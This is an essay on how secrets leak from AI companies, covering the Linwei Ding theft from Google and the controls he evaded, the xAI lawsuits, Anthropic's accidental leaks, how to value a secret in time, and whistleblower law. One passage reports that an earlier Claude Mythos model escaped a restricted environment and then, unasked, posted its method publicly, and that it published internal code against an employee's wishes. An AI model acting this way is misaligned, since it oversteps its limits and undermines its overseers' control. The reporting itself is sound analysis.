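DeepSeek also reported that it had tried a form of search through possible solutions but could not make it work well at scale. Anyone who heard about Q* early and took the name as a clue to the method might have spent months on a similar approach, which could have been the wrong one.

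R1 came 14 months after the first reports about Q* but only a little over four months after o1. The release of o1 was much better evidence than the leak, because anyone could test the model. However, DeepSeek had published the group-comparison technique in February 2024, before o1's release, so it was already working in this direction.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Both claims could be true without an OpenAI employee having leaked the method.

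### An intrusion that stayed secret for over a year

In early 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where staff discussed the company's latest technology. According to the *New York Times*, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and that no information about customers or partners had been stolen.

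News of the break-in stayed out of the press for about 15 months after hundreds of employees had heard it, while GPT-4's design stayed out for only three months after the model's release. One possible reason is that engineers elsewhere had little practical use for news of the break-in, so fewer people had reason to ask about it. But two cases are far too few to establish this.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

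The best evidence of how an insider steals secrets from an AI company comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that lets large numbers of chips train AI models together. The files he took described Google's own AI chips, the systems built from them, and the software that assigns work to them.

The Wire China, which followed the trial, reported that a recruiter introduced Ding to six Chinese companies between 2021 and early 2022, with little success. In spring 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. The copying began soon afterwards, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) and the evidence at trial:

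1. On 21 May 2022 Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal Google account. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600.
2. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares.
3. He spent late October 2022 to late March 2023 in China and helped Rongshu look for investors. Google didn't know about the job.
4. He continued uploading until 2 May 2023. That month, he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, on behalf of his own new company, Zhisuan.
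5. On 24 November 2023 he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as a company that could copy and improve Google's system.
6. On 2 December, still in China, he uploaded more files. This time Google noticed.
7. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding said that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.
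8. He resigned on 26 December. About three days later Google learned of his presentation from someone outside the company, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads.

Google took about 19 months to discover the first uploads. It had several controls that might have caught them:

| Control | Why it didn't stop Ding |
|---|---|
| Only staff who needed the files could open them | His job gave him access |
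| Software logged uploads and looked for suspicious ones | He pasted the material into Apple's Notes application and saved it as PDFs, which removed the author and folder labels that the software relied on |
| Google compared the locations of staff badges and logins | An intern scanned his badge in California while he was in China, and nobody acted on the mismatch |
| Google limited network access for staff travelling in China | He was still able to upload files from there in December 2023 |
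| Staff signed confidentiality agreements and took security training | He signed, but hid both of his outside companies |
| An investigator questioned him | The investigator accepted his account without finding the earlier uploads |

The logging software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If the volume was similar in May 2022, Ding's 129 files on the first day were about one in every 46,500 events. Google found the record when it looked, but had no reason to check Ding's history in particular until the tip.

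Extra monitoring of departing employees would have come too late, because Ding finished his main series of uploads almost eight months before he resigned. As in many of the CERT thefts, he took work from his own area, so compartmentalisation would have reduced the loss only if Google had divided the material more finely than his job required. Access limits did protect some documents. The Wire China reported that the system refused him when he tried to open others shortly before he lost access.

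Estimates of how much Ding took kept rising. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) described more than 500 files. The 2025 indictment put the number above 1,000, and by the trial it was over 1,200, with more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors identified 105 of these documents as trade secrets. Investigators needed a long time to measure this one theft, even though they could examine Google's logs and Ding's accounts.

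### What Ding's case established

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but kept the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

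The timing of the evidence was a problem for the prosecution. The judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files. Ding cited Chinese government policy to investors in November 2023 and applied to a government talent programme around December, both after that period.

On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

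The US government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies in October 2026. China's commerce ministry objected, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus, one of the five, denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to the indictment, a November 2023 agreement gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

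None of this shows that China obtained Google's designs. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, but they did show that he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the 105 documents. The expert was paid, but an investor's decision is consistent with his view. In April 2023, when Ding already had hundreds of the files, Sinovation Ventures turned down his project because his pitch didn't explain the implementation in enough depth.

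Ding could also have passed on knowledge in conversation, which the indictment's file counts would not include. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell its engineers about Google's internal library and whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. By its account, he had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold millions of dollars' worth of xAI shares and copied confidential files to a personal system on 25 July, three days before he resigned. xAI said that it found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of its security logs, and that Li then admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

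If xAI's dates are right, it noticed the alleged copying within about two and a half weeks, compared with 19 months at Google. Li allegedly copied the files just before leaving, when an employer has the most reason to check, so the case is much closer to the usual CERT pattern than Ding's.

xAI sued OpenAI as well in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again, then dismissed it for good in June, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he had disclosed them, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

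The ruling was about whether xAI had alleged enough to connect OpenAI with the copying. It did not decide whether Li took the files. The alleged copying and any benefit to a competitor therefore have to stay separate in the table.

### Accidents at Anthropic, and an AI model that published too much

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice within a week in late March 2026. *Fortune* reported on 26 March that a mistake in setting up the system behind Anthropic's website had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to search for them. The files included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos that described the model as the company's most capable so far. Anthropic announced the model about two weeks later, so it mainly lost control over the timing.

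On 31 March, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code with a file that let outsiders reconstruct the program's readable source code, about half a million lines. Copies spread online within hours, and Anthropic tried to have them removed. This illustrates Wasil and colleagues' point that a company can still publish information it has withheld but can't take back what it has disclosed.

The code showed how the tool manages its memory, asks for permission and divides up a task. A competitor could learn from this design but couldn't reproduce the model that gives the tool much of its ability, because the code contained no model weights. By contrast, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023. Meta had offered them only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and people could run the model straight away.

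Anthropic says its staff are unusually committed to its mission, but their commitment did not prevent either accident. A check that stops a program from being released with the wrong file would have helped more than greater commitment.

AI agents can also publish material without any employee deciding to. Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes two incidents involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to try to escape from a restricted computing environment and send him a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public web pages without being asked. In the other, it put internal coding material on a public page during ordinary work, against the wishes of the employee it was working for.

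Neither incident is publicly known to have helped a competitor. They matter because the employee's discretion made no difference once the model had the material and a way to publish it. An organisation can limit what an agent can read, as with internal assistants, and also where the agent can send material.

### Why the table can't give a leak rate

The table lists ten secrets that got out, but nobody knows how many important secrets the companies had over this period. Ten would be half of 20 secrets but only 0.5% of 2,000. Outsiders don't know about the secrets that held, and they may not know about some that got out.

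Companies rarely provide the missing information. OpenAI has not confirmed the reports about GPT-4, and it kept the forum intrusion from the public. Criminal cases provide much better evidence but, like the CERT cases, they mainly involve stolen files rather than conversations.

The table can't show how long a typical secret lasts either. Suppose five of a company's ten secrets leak after six months and the other five are still safe after three years. An outsider who averaged the known leaks would conclude that secrets last six months. The table can also overstate how long secrets lasted, because its dates are often when the public found out. Researchers at other companies may have known GPT-4's design for months before Hotz described it.

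Independent discovery makes it even harder to tell what effect a leak had. DeepSeek might have found its method without Q*, o1 or any help from OpenAI, and a list of leaks can't show what would have happened without them. The cases therefore don't provide the survival model with *n*, the number of people who knew each secret, or a usable estimate of *p*, the chance that each of them disclosed it.

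### How quickly open models catch up

How long the leading companies stay ahead is another kind of evidence. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Whatever the leaders kept secret typically gave them exclusive use of a given level of ability for only about four months after release.

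The time an open model takes to match a closed model's score is a rough upper bound on lasting advantage. However, this lag is measured from the closed model's release, and its developer may have had the model for some time before that. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, so a four-month lag after release would make 11 months in all. An open model may also reach the same score at a much higher cost, so a secret that makes training cheaper could stay secret long after others have matched the result.

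The lag isn't evidence of leaks, because open developers can also catch up through published research, their own discoveries or larger budgets. They can also train on the answers of closed models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is correct, those companies gained a good deal from Claude without needing a leak from inside Anthropic.

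The four-month figure is also an average over models and tests. R1 followed o1 by about four months, but a specialised technique might remain exclusive for years if no test reveals it.

### What a secret is worth in time

The value of an efficiency secret can be expressed as the time that ordinary progress would take to produce the same gain. If a method cuts the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of *m*, and algorithms in general become *r* times more efficient each year, the method is worth

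12 × ln *m* / ln *r* months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a method that halves the computing power, *m* is 2. With a threefold gain each year, this gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months. With a sixfold gain it gives about 4.6 months. Fast progress makes each secret worth less time, because the rest of the field reaches the same efficiency sooner.

| Saving in computing power | Worth at threefold progress a year | Worth at sixfold progress a year |
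|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.7 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 15 months |

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which matches the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). That paper's 95% confidence interval for the time taken to halve the computing power needed is about five to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 5.3 and 1.8 times. A single method that halves the computing power needed could therefore be worth about five to 14 months of progress.

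Their data end in 2023, before reasoning models. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year, which would make the same method worth six months. This is an executive's estimate, not a measurement, but it falls between the table's two columns. The sixfold column is best read as a faster case that the evidence doesn't rule out.

An average rate of progress may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 and found that most saved little computing power in small experiments. Much of the total gain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grew with the amount of computing power. If so, a few ideas are worth years of average progress and most are worth weeks. The same secret could also be worth far more to a company with a huge data centre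 than to one with little computing power. Google published the transformer, which produced the largest single gain of the period, so other companies could use it without a leak.

The calculation so far covers only algorithmic progress, but developers also use more computing power each year. If computing power grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate that Epoch AI estimated for leading models in 2024, and algorithms improve threefold, the combined gain is 12-fold. A method that halves the computing power needed is worth only about 3.3 months of overall progress at that rate, or 2.6 months if algorithms improve sixfold.

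These figures measure the size of a lead, not how long it lasts. For example, a company might have a method worth 7.6 months that a competitor would find independently after four. If the method leaks after one month, the competitor gets it three months early. After the fourth month, both companies would have had it anyway, although the competitor may keep customers it won in the meantime.

The slowdown from security measures can be measured in the same units. Aschenbrenner's illustrative 10% slowdown would lose a company about 1.2 months of progress in a year. If the measures protected only one method worth 7.6 months, and no competitor would find it independently within the year, they would have to cut the chance of a leak by about 16 percentage points to make up for the slowdown. With sixfold progress, the cut would have to be about 26 points. A company with several such methods would need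 a smaller cut for each, since the same measures protect all of them. But if competitors found the methods independently within the year, the company would end the year 1.2 months behind where it could have been, and only the benefits of a temporary lead would offset that loss.

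## Contracts, trade-secret law and protected disclosure

A confidentiality agreement slows research far less than strict compartmentalisation does, because employees sign it once and carry on working. If an employee takes a secret to a competitor, the company can sue. But it has to show a court what the secret was, which is difficult when the employee remembers the secret and didn't copy it. The law also protects some people who disclose secrets to report a crime or a danger.

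### What counts as a trade secret

The main US federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). Under this act, information is a trade secret if:

- its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret
- it is valuable because people who could profit from it don't generally know it
- those people couldn't readily find it out by proper means.

Trade-secret law allows people to discover a secret independently or by taking a product apart to see how it works. DeepSeek, for example, broke no trade-secret law by finding some of the ideas behind o1 for itself. The owner therefore also has to show misappropriation, meaning that someone acquired the secret improperly, or disclosed or used it without permission. According to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a note by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the most important details in a complaint are what the secrets are, how the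 owner protected them, and how the defendant got and used them.

Courts don't expect perfect security. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to define confidential information clearly in their agreements, give staff only the access their work requires, and have departing employees swear they have kept no confidential material. The separate agreement for each compartment at RAND's ISL3 would also be useful evidence, since an employee who had signed one could hardly claim not to know the material was secret.

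A company that let all its staff read everything, and relied on their shared mission to keep them quiet, could have trouble meeting the first condition. If an employee took a secret, a court could find that the company had done too little to protect it, even if its staff had been discreet for years. So even a company that fully trusts its employees has a legal reason to restrict access.

### What a researcher may take in her head

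A researcher who leaves after three years of training large models may have become good at noticing when a run is about to fail, a skill she can use anywhere. She may also remember the exact settings that made her employer's last training run cheaper, and those could be a trade secret even if she never wrote them down. Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's files, was therefore wrong to suggest that knowledge stops being confidential when a person leaves the job.

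Much of what she knows falls between these two examples. She may remember that a certain kind of data helped less than expected, without recalling the numbers. Information about what fails can be a trade secret, but her old employer would struggle to prove that she used it, because the only visible effect might be that her new team didn't run a particular experiment.

California courts are wary of trade-secret claims against employees who change jobs. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a legal commentary, cites *Hooked Media v. Apple*, a 2020 case that Apple won as the defendant. The court held that a company can't sue a former employee merely for using his own knowledge in a new job, since that would amount to a ban on competing that he had never agreed to.

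Confidentiality agreements can cover information that is not a trade secret, such as launch dates, but courts may not enforce terms that are too broad. In 2020, a California appeals court refused to enforce the trading firm TGS's confidentiality terms against a former employee because they were so broad that they would have kept him out of his profession. Aschenbrenner cited trading firms as proof that private companies can protect secrets that are quick to explain, but at least in California, they cannot do so with contracts that claim everything an employee has learned.

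### Moving between employers in California and London

A non-compete agreement stops someone from joining a competitor whatever they know, so the employer does not have to prove that they misused a secret. California has long refused to enforce such agreements against employees. Since January 2024 it has also let employees sue over them, required companies to tell staff that the terms are void, and extended the ban to agreements signed in other states. According to Mondaq, trade-secret law is one of the few ways left for a company to stop an engineer from helping a rival. US companies filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before.

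Under the DTSA, a judge may restrict someone's new job only on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, not merely because of what they know, so companies can't use the Act as a substitute for a non-compete. This makes it much harder to stop a researcher who leaves with only what she remembers. When a judge temporarily barred Xuechen Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, xAI had accused him of copying files.

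British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Employers can also put staff on "garden leave", paying them through their notice period while keeping them away from work. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some of its London researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months, with pay.

Paying departing researchers to wait before joining a competitor is expensive, but it suits secrets that soon lose their value. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a researcher who waits six months or a year may arrive with ideas that her new employer already has. The restriction works equally well on careful and careless people, and the company doesn't have to identify any particular secret. However, it also restricts people who would not have taken any secrets. Nando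 de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff regularly contacted him in despair about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

A London researcher who moves to San Francisco might ask a California court to declare her restriction void. A British court could still order her to honour it, and it isn't clear how a conflict between the two courts would end.

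### What xAI had to show

xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to turn a series of departures into a legal claim. Its first version relied on eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Judge Rita Lin dismissed it that February. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

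By the end, xAI's case depended on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had described how it trained its Grok 4 model. Mondaq explains the two reasons why Judge Lin found this insufficient:

- xAI had not plausibly shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. It relied on a slide that Li had allegedly marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have taken the word to refer to the recruitment process.
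- Even if Li had revealed secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had listened. Under the DTSA, as the judge read it, a company acquires a secret unlawfully only if it actively tries to get it.

The judge also called the recruiting steps "routine", according to Blumberg in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. Employers can ask candidates about their past work without encouraging them to steal.

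The second reason matters more in AI research than in most industries, because a listener may benefit from hearing just a short idea. A company that knowingly uses a secret it has heard can still be liable, but the original owner can't see what happens inside a competitor's research. This makes it much easier to sue the person who disclosed the secret than the company that used it.

The Straits Times reported that Judge Lin considered further attempts "futile" when she dismissed the case for good in June 2026. xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked for about $1 million in legal fees. The court refused OpenAI's request on 30 September. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the court found xAI's claims had fallen short but were not objectively specious. No ruling on the appeal has been reported.

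Apple made much more specific allegations when it sued OpenAI in July 2026. It claims that a former engineer downloaded files from Apple's network while working for OpenAI, and that an OpenAI executive asked candidates to bring parts of unreleased products to interviews. If true, these would be active attempts to obtain secrets. Apple hasn't proved the allegations. In October, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster timetable (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). Apple's case may also be stronger because it involves hardware rather than a training method, since a borrowed circuit board is easier to show to a jury than a conversation.

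### Who may report what, and to whom

Four sets of rules, one of them only proposed, matter most to someone at an AI company who wants to report a danger.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity in the DTSA | Any individual, including contractors | A trade secret, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal |
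| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate |
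| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's reporting channel or a public authority, and in some circumstances the public |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal leading AI technology, violations of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, Congress, or people in the company who can act |

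The DTSA immunity stops a company from suing someone under trade-secret law, but not from dismissing them. Employers must mention the immunity in employees' confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees in trade-secret suits against those employees.

SB 53 forbids retaliation and bans contracts that prevent a protected report. But it leaves out most engineers and sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The risk must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this is too narrow. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected a hypothetical employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and warned a government body.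 Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, although New York's is an exception.

The EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but staff may go straight to a public authority instead. They may go public if they have reported to an authority and it hasn't acted in time, usually within three months. They may go public immediately if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach properly. A report that meets the directive's conditions doesn't break trade-secret law.

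The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, has broader coverage than SB 53. It would entitle workers who suffered retaliation to reinstatement, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights, even one that sent disputes to private arbitration. The bill would also cover warnings about poor security, such as Aschenbrenner's memo on espionage, at least when he gave it to managers. For disclosures to a board member, a court might have to decide whether that person counts as someone "working for the employer".

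Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI whistleblower bill in May 2025. In September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain in mid-November. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next Congress.

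Congress could also weaken California's existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package of House bills that would replace the state's frontier-safety rules with federal ones. It isn't clear whether SB 53's protections for employees would survive.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

American interest in these laws grew after OpenAI's contracts became public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the shares in the company's value that they had already earned.

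Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. He could therefore talk about the terms, which people who had signed had to keep secret. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

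On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

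1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that staff had already earned.
2. Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Staff could also discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

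The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it before going public.

Companies have gone furthest on the first principle. Besides releasing its former staff, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and set up an anonymous hotline. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included similar clauses, and let the people who had signed them speak about safety. It later promised not to use such terms to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

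SB 53 now requires part of the second principle. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let safety staff report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly, and tell directors about the reports at least quarterly. The law doesn't require a route to an independent organisation. None of the leading developers seems to have accepted the fourth principle, which would require them to give up the right to dismiss someone for a deliberate leak.

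### One employee and four possible listeners

Suppose an employee in San Francisco tests unreleased models for a large developer. She finds that one can plan and carry out attacks on hospital networks. The company intends to release it next week with safeguards she thinks will fail, and she reasonably believes that more than 50 people could die. She could tell her manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist. The table compares her position with that of a colleague in Dublin who has the same information.

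| Listener | California today | If the federal bill passed | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected, because of her job | Protected | Protected if she reports a breach of the AI Act |
| A regulator | Protected against retaliation; her position under trade-secret law depends on whether she suspects a violation | Protected, with some doubt about trade secrets | Protected on the same condition |
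| An outside evaluator | Only as far as the company allows | No additional protection | Unclear |
| A journalist | Not protected by these laws | Not protected by the bill | Protected in some circumstances |

Her manager is legally the safest person to tell. She doesn't have to be right about the danger, but she needs reasonable cause to believe it exists. If she worked on the app's design instead, SB 53 wouldn't cover her. She could use California's general whistleblower law, but only if she suspected that the company was breaking a law or regulation.

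If she reports to the state attorney general, it matters a great deal whether she can identify a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the release would break the company's framework, she can report a suspected violation and the DTSA immunity should apply. If the framework is weak, the danger may be legal. SB 53 would still protect her job, but the company might argue that the immunity didn't cover any trade secrets she had revealed. The same doubt could arise under the federal bill, which protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure. She can reduce the risk by describing the test results and leaving out the model's design, and she can consult a lawyer in confidence before deciding.

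An evaluator such as METR may be better able than a regulator to judge whether she is right. If the company has hired METR to test the model and allows her to discuss it with them, she isn't leaking anything. Her position is less clear when the permission is vague, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 illustrates. None of the American rules in the table lists an evaluator as someone she may tell. The DTSA immunity does cover disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, which might include sending a report through an evaluator, but relying on that would be a considerable risk.

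If the employee in San Francisco tells a journalist, the company can probably dismiss her and may be able to sue. Even if she says only that she considers the release dangerous, without revealing any training method, her contract may also cover test results and release plans. Her colleague in Dublin would have a better chance of legal protection, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. If the company had failed to do so and the danger was imminent, EU law could protect even a disclosure to the press. It's much less clear whether the San Francisco employee could rely on EU law by reporting to a European authority, since her contract and her employer are American.

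### Whether she should follow the company's procedure

The company has good reasons to want her to report internally. She has seen her own tests, but in a compartmentalised organisation another team may already have fixed the problem without her knowing, and someone with wider access can check. If she gives a journalist enough detail to prove her point, she may also show attackers how to use the model against hospitals. A company whose staff decide for themselves what to disclose will probably tell fewer of them about the next dangerous result, and it may be more reluctant to give outside evaluators access.

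Her case for going outside the organisation depends partly on who runs the internal procedure. If the executives who approved the release also judge her complaint, she has little reason to expect a different answer. She has only a week, while the EU directive generally allows an authority three months to respond. The federal bill would let her sue if the Labor Department hadn't decided a retaliation complaint within 180 days, but that would only help with her job, not the hospitals.

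An employee who reports a concern would also have to prove that any punishment was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 eases this burden of proof for the staff it covers. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the decision to punish her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

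An employee who is strongly committed to the mission may not stop when her manager refuses. If there is no one the law lets her safely tell, she may turn to a journalist, over whom the company has the least control. Protecting disclosures to evaluators, on condition that they keep technical details confidential, would give her another option. The company would still have reason to worry about evaluators who also work with its competitors, so the rule would need to limit what evaluators could pass on and to whom.
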